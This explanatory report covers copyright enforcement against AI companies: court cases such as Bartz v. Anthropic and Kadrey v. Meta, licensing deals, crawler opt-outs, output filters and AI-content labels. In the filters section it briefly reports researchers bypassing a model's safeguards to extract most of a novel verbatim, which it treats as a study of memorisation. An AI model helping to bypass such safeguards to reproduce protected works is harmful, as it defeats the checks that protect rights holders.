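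The deals were private and temporary, and in March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew them. Designation would probably have led Meta to block news again. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge that large platforms could not avoid by removing news, with a discount for those that paid publishers.

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 covered large platforms that made news available, including through links, unless they had reached acceptable deals with publishers. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, so the act did not apply to it, and publishers lost both Meta's payments and the traffic from its platforms. Google also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption. The government's draft rules had implied a figure of about C$172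 million. A collective distributes the money among news organisations, with at most 30% going to private broadcasters and at most 7% to the public broadcaster.

Meta could drop news more easily than Google because people go to Google to find news but open Facebook and Instagram mainly for other things. Meta said news made up about 3% of what users saw in their feeds. In August 2024 the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, reported that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram in the first year of the block, and that about 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. The engagement figure counts likes, comments and shares, so it does not show how many readers the outlets lost on their own websites.

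## AI training and copyright since 2022

Search engines copy works to help people find them, whereas generative AI companies copy works to build software that can write, draw or compose, and its output may compete with the originals. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and artists and a photo agency were suing other AI companies by early 2023. Plaintiffs had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

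### Where the copying happens

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. To train one on a novel, a company must buy a copy, license a file, scrape a website (copy its pages automatically) or download the book from a pirate library. Engineers then make a working copy, strip out headers and page numbers, and convert the words into numbers. Training software copies the converted text many times while it adjusts the parameters.

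The finished model may have memorised parts of the novel, so that a user who asks for a passage gets it almost word for word. A chatbot can also copy a text it never memorised by fetching a web page while answering and repeating part of it.

Each of these acts can infringe copyright on its own. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in a New York case in October 2026 that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched web pages in its answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Reproduction is also much easier to detect than training, because anyone can test what a chatbot will reproduce, but outsiders seldom know what a company trained it on until a lawsuit forces the company to hand over its records.

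### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California described in detail how the company got its books.

In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. The company took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Judge Alsup found that the company could have bought books but wanted to avoid what chief executive Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog".

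Anthropic later became wary of training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept its copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent large publishers an email or two about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought printed books in bulk instead. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

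On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on training, on scanning the purchased books and on keeping the pirated ones. He held that training was fair use, likening a model to an aspiring writer who reads and memorises many books and then writes something new, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorised their books. But the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic ran software that filtered its answers. Alsup also refused to count two harms to the authors' market, competition from the many new books that people could write with Claude and the loss of fees for training licences.

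Scanning was fair use too, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not passed any on. But keeping the pirated books was not fair use. Alsup held that a company could not justify building a permanent library of stolen books by saying it might train on some of them, and that buying a copy later did not excuse the theft.

That left Anthropic facing a trial set for December 2025 over the library alone. The authors now represented the owners of hundreds of thousands of other books, and the potential damages ran into hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Alsup gave it preliminary approval before retiring, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final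 approval on 20 July 2026.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Claim rates in consumer class actions are often below 10%, though few of those offer payments this large. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the statutory minimum of $750 a book and about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. The settlement is roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little, but Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial.

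She awarded the authors' lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. That leaves about $2,900 a book before other costs. Authors and publishers of general books normally split this money equally.

The 482,000 books are only about 7% of the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded. Many of the other copies were duplicates, and the settlement excluded books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time, which left out many foreign authors.

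Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It may keep the models it trained on them. The authors gave up only their claims about Anthropic's conduct up to August 2025. They did not license future training, and they can still sue if Claude reproduces their books. Some authors and publishers opted out, and their own suits against Anthropic continue.

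Alsup's finding on training is one trial judge's ruling, which no other judge has to follow, and the settlement ended any chance that an appeals court would review it in this case. An Anthropic lawyer nonetheless said after the final approval that the finding "remains the law today".

### Kadrey v. Meta and the flood of competing books

Two days later, another judge in the same court disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Richard Kadrey and other authors had sued Meta, which trained its Llama models on books from "shadow libraries", sites that offer books free even if they are in copyright. Meta had tried to license books from publishers but gave up when that proved harder than it expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

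Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered no useful evidence that Llama hurt their sales. He wrote that his decision meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", and he thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful in most cases. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes his prediction that authors with better evidence of market harm would often win.

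Chhabria's main worry was market dilution, meaning that a model trained on novels can produce so many new ones that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if no new book copies an old one. Alsup had compared this to the competition that comes from teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria answered that children who learn to write don't produce competing books at anything like a model's scale. The disagreement affects enforcement because, if courts count dilution as harm, an author can win without finding a copied sentence, but must prove with sales data that AI-written books took readers away.

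The judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria treated the downloading and the training as one use with one purpose, while Alsup judged them separately, as Goodwin points out in *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). Anthropic and Meta had both taken books from pirate libraries for similar reasons, but Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle and Meta won its fair use ruling. Chhabria did leave open a claim that Meta had uploaded books to strangers while downloading them.

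### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

By late October 2026 one federal appeals court had ruled on AI training, in a case about a search tool. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built software that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone is free to copy. But Ross needed examples of good answers to train on, so a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

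The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The trial judge found that the writers had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the judgment against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

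Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The judges called its use of the headnotes "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), because Ross had used Westlaw's work for the same purpose as Westlaw. They also took into account the developing market for headnotes as training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not shown that it licensed them to others. Mills notes that the company was already training its own AI on them. Alsup had refused to count such lost licence fees.

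The judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative and could only return existing text, which limits the ruling. But Ross lost even though it never showed users a headnote, so keeping copyrighted text out of a chatbot's output is not always a defence. A chatbot trained on novels is, however, a less direct substitute for a novel than Ross was for Westlaw. Copyright lawyers expect judges in generative AI cases to take up the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

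Critics dispute whether copyright protected the headnotes in the first place. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea, and headnotes often follow the court's own language closely. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied this rule. If so, Ross copied little protected material.

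### The American cases still undecided

The largest pending dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The Authors Guild filed one in September 2023, and *The New York Times* filed another that December. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not ruled by 11 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

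News publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for statutory damages, the minimum total would be about $8.1 billion. Rijo reports that the US government filed a brief in favour of fair use.

Much of the argument is about licences. A lost fee harms an author only if training isn't fair use, yet courts consider that harm when deciding whether it is. They have tried to avoid this circularity by asking whether a market in licences exists or is likely to develop, which is why Texaco lost to the scientific publishers. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told Stein that a robust market for training licences already exists. Matthew Sag, a law professor, disagreed, arguing in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that companies sign such deals to get access to material or avoid lawsuits, and that nobody could license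 content on the scale of the internet. If Stein accepts the Alliance's view, every deal an AI company signs weakens the fair use defence of those that haven't signed.

Music publishers including Universal and Concord sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, in a case now before federal judge Eumi Lee in California. Unlike Bartz, the suit challenges Claude's output as well as its training. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to treating AI "mash-ups" of lyrics as fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute. On 4 November a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims over another 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again, according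 to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Suno, which generates songs from written descriptions, faced nine music cases in California, Massachusetts and Illinois in late November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. That month, The Chicks and other performers joined another kind of claim against it, based on rights in their voices and identities rather than copyright.

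Film studios' lawsuits have focused on what AI models generate. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same that September. A studio can include a generated picture of Darth Vader in its complaint without knowing what was in the training data, which is the hardest thing to prove. Midjourney filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the New York cases.

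### Breaking locks to get training data

Some plaintiffs now invoke the 1998 ban on bypassing digital locks. In September 2025 record companies added a claim that Suno had collected recordings by "stream-ripping" YouTube, which means defeating the encryption that stops people from saving what they play. Suno replied that YouTube's encryption controls only copying, and that the ban does not stop users from bypassing that kind of lock. In a claim made on 19 October 2026, Canadian news publishers alleged that Anthropic had scraped their sites and bypassed technical protections, according to Mills.

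This route appeals to rights holders because a company that wins on fair use could still lose on circumvention. Fair use is not among the ban's listed exceptions, although courts disagree about how far the ban reaches people who copy lawfully. Damages start at $200 per violation, so a company that ripped a million recordings would risk at least $200 million. But the ban covers only measures that control access. In December 2025 Stein dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt files, because such a file is only a request to crawlers to stay away.

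### Germany, Britain and the EU

European courts have no open-ended fair use rule, so their cases have depended on more specific questions, such as whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. GEMA, the music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA. It held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that memorised text was a copy, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. EU law allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner opts out, but the court held that this exception did not cover lyrics stored in a model. OpenAI could appeal.

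A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion on a similar point. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that people in Britain could download. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's photographs, but she later let Getty appeal. She did find limited trade mark infringement because some generated pictures carried versions of Getty's watermark.

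The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because GEMA could show that nine particular texts came out of the model almost intact, while Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. The claim Getty abandoned, about training, may matter more for enforcement. Kazaa's owners registered in Vanuatu to stay out of reach, but an AI developer only has to train its model on computers in another country and can then offer it almost everywhere.

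German judges have been more lenient about gathering data. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures. LAION was compiling a public list of billions of images and used the download to check the picture against its caption. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025, holding that the mining exceptions covered the download.

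The EU's Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI in April 2025. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles at length. The Hungarian judge asked whether such an answer makes the article available to the public, whether training counts as reproduction, and whether the text and data mining exception permits it. The Court of Justice's answers to such questions bind national courts throughout the EU, unlike the Munich and Hamburg rulings.

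### Licences and what they cost

Rights holders have been suing AI companies and signing contracts with them at the same time. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, keeps a running list of the lawsuits and contracts involving news publishers. The companies rarely publish the terms, so most of the known sums come from press reports.

| Parties | Announced or reported | What the deal covers | Known sum |
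|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Current and archived journalism | Reportedly more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | Selected older non-fiction books, for three years | $5,000 a book, half to the author |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | Articles and recipes | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
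| Universal Music and Udio | October 2025 | Lawsuit settlement and licences for a new service | Undisclosed |
| Warner Music and Suno | November 2025 | Lawsuit settlement and licences for new models | Undisclosed |
| Disney and OpenAI | December 2025 | More than 200 characters for the video generator Sora | Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI |

The Disney deal ended after OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney did not make its planned investment. The money would have gone from the copyright owner to the AI company, which suggests that Disney valued a stake in the technology at least as much as a licence fee.

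The music deals changed the products. Udio, a song generator like Suno, stopped letting users download their songs when it settled with Universal, to keep AI music inside its service. Suno promised Warner that it would launch licensed models, retire the old ones and restrict downloads to paying customers. The lawsuits threatened these small companies' entire businesses, which gave the labels the same kind of leverage they once had over Napster's investors.

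### What enforcement has changed so far

The clearest change is payment for past acts. The owners of about 482,000 books are entitled to a sum per book well above the statutory minimum, and most have claimed it. But Anthropic paid for keeping pirated files, not for training on books, and the payment depended on evidence of seven million downloads that the authors might never have seen without a lawsuit.

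At least one company, Anthropic, has also changed its sources, moving from pirate sites to printed books before any judge had ruled on its conduct. This is good evidence that legal risk affected its choices, since it already had the pirated books and spent many millions of dollars on print copies. It is weaker evidence about the industry. If the plaintiffs prove their claims about YouTube and the Canadian news sites, some companies replaced one unlawful source with another.

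Authors don't necessarily earn money from the new sources. HarperCollins charged $5,000 to license a book for three years, and Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each book it had pirated. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can also buy a second-hand copy, scan it and train on it for a small fraction of either price, and the author earns nothing from the second-hand sale. Publishers can hope to sell licences mainly when they offer something a scanned paperback lacks, such as a clean file, fresh news or a promise not to sue.

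Training itself has changed least. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria ordered a company to stop training or to delete a model, and Ross had closed years before it lost its appeal. The Munich judges forbade OpenAI to keep the nine songs' lyrics in its models, but OpenAI may find it easier to block them in its models' answers than to remove them from the parameters. So far the firmest promises to retire models have come from contracts such as Warner's with Suno, which bind only the companies that sign them.

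## Opt-out signals, filters and labels for AI systems

Most website owners, authors and artists have no contract with an AI company, so they depend on technical measures that developers adopt voluntarily or under a legal duty. Opt-out signals mark pages that crawlers should not copy, output filters stop a model from reproducing works it was trained on, and labels identify AI-generated material.

### Who refuses AI crawlers

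AI companies use crawlers to collect training data, to build an index for AI search, and to fetch pages while a chatbot is answering a question. OpenAI's crawlers for these jobs are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. A site owner who wants to refuse them by name must list all three in robots.txt, then do the same for every other company's crawlers.

Prominent websites refuse AI crawlers most often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites disallowed GPTBot in September 2025, compared with about a tenth of the top million. The share was 34.2% among news outlets and 4.0% among shopping sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while only 9.1% of misinformation sites did so. Crawlers that obey these requests therefore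 lose access to reliable news faster than to unreliable news.

Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Many of those owners had not made the choice themselves. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, writes its customers' robots.txt files. In August or early September 2026 it added a line that allows search engines but refuses AI training, and 60% to 67% of its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops now carry it. That default accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Where owners had to switch on a similar setting themselves, at most 2.1% did. The law is unsettled on whether a platform's default counts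 as the copyright owner's decision.

Surveys can also miss sites that opt out. Many rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that is a major source of training data. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it rarely appear in the archive. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those in the archive.

Individual artists have the least control. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it, but most did not trust AI companies to obey it.

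Site owners who block AI crawlers can lose readers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking them, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Blocking Google is a harder choice because its main crawler serves both its search engine and its AI products. Cloudflare estimates, as quoted in Chowdhury (2026), *terms.txt*, that Google's search engine supplies roughly 88% of sites' referral traffic.

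### Whether the crawlers obey

Tests of compliance have given very different results, largely because researchers looked at different crawlers, at different times, and counted different things.

Researchers at an American university put three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on working websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots that analyse sites for search marketing complied most often, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers fell in between. Some apparent violations came from other bots using the name of a compliant crawler.

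Liu and colleagues found better compliance among the large AI companies when they monitored crawlers visiting test sites they had set up. Of the eight AI crawlers whose behaviour they could judge, seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's crawler. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. They also tested 23 crawlers that fetch pages for other companies' AI assistants, and most ignored the file.

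ChatGPT-User was among the crawlers that obeyed in that test. But when Cui, Zha and colleagues ran their own web server for *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, it fetched pages that robots.txt disallowed, although OpenAI's documentation said at the time that it would comply. OpenAI now says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each fetch.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fetch in the autumn of 2026 by asking AI services questions about pages on two servers they controlled and recording every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and neither did any fetcher that the researchers could trace to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The servers' robots.txt files allowed every crawler, so no service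 fetched a forbidden page in the test.

xAI's fetcher is also hard to turn away by other means. It identified itself as an ordinary browser on an Apple computer, sent a median of six requests per question and used more than a thousand networks. A site owner who blocks crawlers by name would not recognise it.

A chatbot can also repeat a page's content without visiting the page. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a different home town for the same person. When a chatbot repeated one of those details, the researchers could tell which crawler had collected it. Of the 18 chatbots whose answers could be traced to a crawler, ten repeated details shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, a smaller search engine.

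The researchers then blocked all crawlers with robots.txt. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating the sites' content, and the same number did so when the sites were offline. Only DuckDuckGo's chatbot stopped in both cases. The results show that an owner who changes her mind may have to leave search engines altogether to get her pages out of AI answers, and even then only after a delay. They do not show that twelve companies broke the rules, because the crawlers had collected the pages before the block.

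Liu and colleagues measured whether a named crawler stays away from a site, while Seiden and colleagues measured whether the site's content stays out of AI systems. A photographer who blocks GPTBot cares about the second, which she can't learn from logs of GPTBot's visits. Her best evidence would come from comparing her published work with what chatbots produce, but few owners have time to do that.

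### Europe's legal opt-out

The law article *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) notes that ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal in the United States. The EU has given opt-outs legal force. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, but owners can opt out by expressly reserving that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. If they do, a developer needs a licence.

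Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to adopt a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs, wherever they train the models. This makes it harder for a developer to escape the rule by training abroad, which is how Stability AI avoided a British ruling on training. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

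The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals when they crawl for training data. They also promise not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, to avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright, to take reasonable steps against infringing output, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

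The promise about robots.txt concerns training, so OpenAI can argue that it doesn't cover fetching a page to answer a question. The code also says that signing it does not prove compliance with copyright law.

According to Lawenda, courts and legislators still disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. Germany requires a machine-readable form, Poland also calls for metadata, and Slovakia specifies no form. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while a Budapest court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. In the LAION case, a Hamburg judge suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might be enough, since software can now read it. The appeals court called the question disputed, and the case went to Germany's highest civil court, which held a hearing in September 2026.

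The Commission consulted on a list of accepted signals in December 2025 and January 2026 but had not published the list by October 2026. Until it does, a cautious owner has to use several signals at once, and a developer can dispute any of them.

### New standards, blocks and tolls

Robots.txt can only allow or disallow a named crawler. A site cannot use it to permit indexing of a page but forbid training on it, or to verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot comes from OpenAI. Engineers are working on these two problems separately.

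The Internet Engineering Task Force published the 2022 version of robots.txt. One of its groups is drafting a vocabulary for preferences, such as refusing AI training, that sites could attach to robots.txt or to individual pages. The group's charter excludes enforcement. A second group is drafting Web Bot Auth, in which a crawler signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a key that the crawler's operator has published. The second group adopted it as a working document in September 2026. Websites can use the signatures to verify a crawler's identity, but a crawler can stay anonymous by not signing.

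Earlier attempts at a better signal spread slowly. The TDM Reservation Protocol, designed for the European opt-out, was the main signal in at most 1.73% of opt-outs in each of Lawenda's five countries. Content Signals, the format behind the Shoptet line, spread much further because a platform installed it for its customers.

Network operators have gone further and enforced opt-out requests by blocking crawlers. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of websites, introduced a tool in December 2024 that turns a site's robots.txt rules into blocks, according to PPC Land. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare then announced that, for domains joining from 15 September 2026, it would by default block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertising.

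Liu and colleagues found that blocking services offered stronger protection than robots.txt but worked from incomplete lists of AI crawlers. These services have to recognise a crawler disguised as a browser by its behaviour, and a wrong guess can shut out human readers.

Cloudflare has also been privately testing Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. It lets a site charge a crawler for each page it fetches, and Cloudflare collects the money. A year later Cloudflare began changing to Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their material appears in an answer. Findings by Chen and colleagues support the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question, so a publisher that charges per fetch may be paid once for many answers. Under Pay Per Use, however, a publisher has to trust the AI company's count of answers, whereas it can count fetches in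 its own records.

Cloudflare supports its case with figures on how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends back. In mid-2026 Google's figure was about five, OpenAI's was in the high hundreds and Anthropic's was just under 2,000, down from about 38,000 a year earlier. Chowdhury warns that the figures can overstate the imbalance because there is often no record of where visitors from apps came from. Chowdhury also cautions that Cloudflare sells a remedy for the imbalance it measures.

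### Filters on what models produce

A filter deals with a work after the model has been trained on it, and only the developer can install one. Developers first delete duplicates from the training data, because models memorise repeated text best. They also train models to decline requests for long passages and add software that checks each answer before the user sees it.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has a filter of this last kind. When a customer turns it on, it compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, with public code on GitHub, and withholds any suggestion that matches or nearly matches. Like Content ID, such a filter needs a database of what to look for, and a loose paraphrase will get past it.

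Filters have already affected lawsuits. Anthropic's filters helped it in the Bartz case. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. Judge Lee approved that agreement and two months later refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the publishers' lyrics. The Munich court, however, viewed memorised lyrics as copies in themselves, which would mean that the infringement continues even when a filter keeps the lyrics out of the model's output.

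In January 2026, Stanford researchers reported testing such safeguards by trying to extract books from four commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. These are close to worst cases, since few books have been copied and quoted online as much as Harry Potter. In the Kadrey case, Meta's expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

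Cui and colleagues tested 2,622 sentences from websites and found that closed commercial models had memorised 382 of them (15%) and open models 93 (4%). Some of the memorised sentences came from American local news sites that disallowed AI crawlers. The models may have learned these sentences before the sites did so, or from copies elsewhere, so the result is better evidence that the models lacked output filters than that crawlers ignored the sites' rules.

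Tests designed to extract text cannot show how often ordinary users receive it. *The New York Times* filed about a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, and OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce them. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, which let the publishers look for copying in normal use.

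Characters are harder to filter than text because every picture of Mario is new and has no fixed wording to match. Blocking his name is not enough, since a team led from Princeton showed in 2024 that the words "videogame" and "plumber" alone could make image generators draw him. A filter therefore has to recognise the character in the finished picture.

The studios argue that developers could do more. In their complaint against Midjourney, Disney and Universal pointed out that the company already had technical measures against violent and nude images. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video generator in September 2025, it let users generate characters unless the owner opted out. Within days, after complaints, it said it would give owners control closer to an opt-in.

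Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, do not have to use any of these filters. The developer can reduce what the model memorises before release, but software that checks answers runs on the developer's own service, and people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

### Labels on what AI has made

Labels identify machine-made work to viewers, listeners and platforms. This helps a streaming service, for example, decide what to recommend or pay for, but it does not stop copying.

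A watermark is a pattern hidden in the work itself. Google's SynthID slightly changes the pixels of a picture in a way that viewers can't see but a detector can find. When a model writes text, several next words would often do equally well, and SynthID uses a secret key to slightly shift which one the model picks. A detector with the key then checks whether a passage matches the key's pattern more often than expected by chance. The method works better on long passages than on short factual answers, which leave the model little choice of words.

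Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file. The main format, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or image generator records what made the file, editing software can add what changed, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. The signature confirms the record's source but can't show whether the picture is misleading.

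Both kinds of label can be lost or removed before a work reaches its audience, so the absence of a label proves nothing. Platforms may also fail to show a label that is present. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in its description.

Detectors are less reliable on the open web than in tests. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a much older kind of label, the visible watermarks that photographers and agencies put on their pictures, in a public training set of 12.8 billion captioned images. They estimated that 9% to 13% of the images carry one. On a standard test set, their best detector found 96% of the watermarks, and 97% of the pictures it flagged had one. On 955 images from the training set, it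 found 52% of the watermarks, and only 43% of the pictures it flagged had one.

Part of that fall occurred because only 11% of the web images had watermarks, compared with half the standard test pictures, so false alarms made up a larger share of the flags on the web images. That difference alone would have lowered the share of correct flags from 97% to about 83%. The rest of the fall occurred because the detectors were less accurate on the web images, mainly from mistaking other text in a picture for a watermark.

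Unmarked AI text has proved even harder to detect. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in July 2023, six months after launch. In OpenAI's tests, it had recognised only 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

Music services have had more success, because song generators leave regular traces in the sound. The French streaming service Deezer began detecting AI-generated tracks in early 2025, when it received about 10,000 a day. By April 2026 it was receiving about 75,000 a day, or 44% of new uploads. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. They attracted only 1% to 3% of listening, and Deezer judged about 85% of those streams to be faked to collect royalties, so it does not pay for them.

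In a published experiment, Deezer's researchers built a detector that was 99.8% accurate, but warned that it could do much worse on music from generators missing from its training data. Deezer's figures imply about 95,000 human-made tracks a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.2% of them would mislabel about 190 a day, or 70,000 a year, and each would lose its place in recommendations. Spotify relies mainly on labels and distributors to declare how a track used AI, which avoids false alarms but depends on the honesty of people who may gain from not disclosing it.

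A correct label also does not settle the copyright question. Deezer's detector can identify songs made by a generator, but it cannot determine whether the generator's maker had permission to train on anyone's recordings.

Governments have begun to make labels compulsory:

| Where | Since | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | AI services and online platforms | Visible labels, plus hidden ones in the file's data; platforms must check for them |
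| EU | August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market | Companies that provide generators | Machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text |
| California | August 2026 | Generators with more than a million monthly users | Hidden marks in images, video and sound, and a free detection tool |

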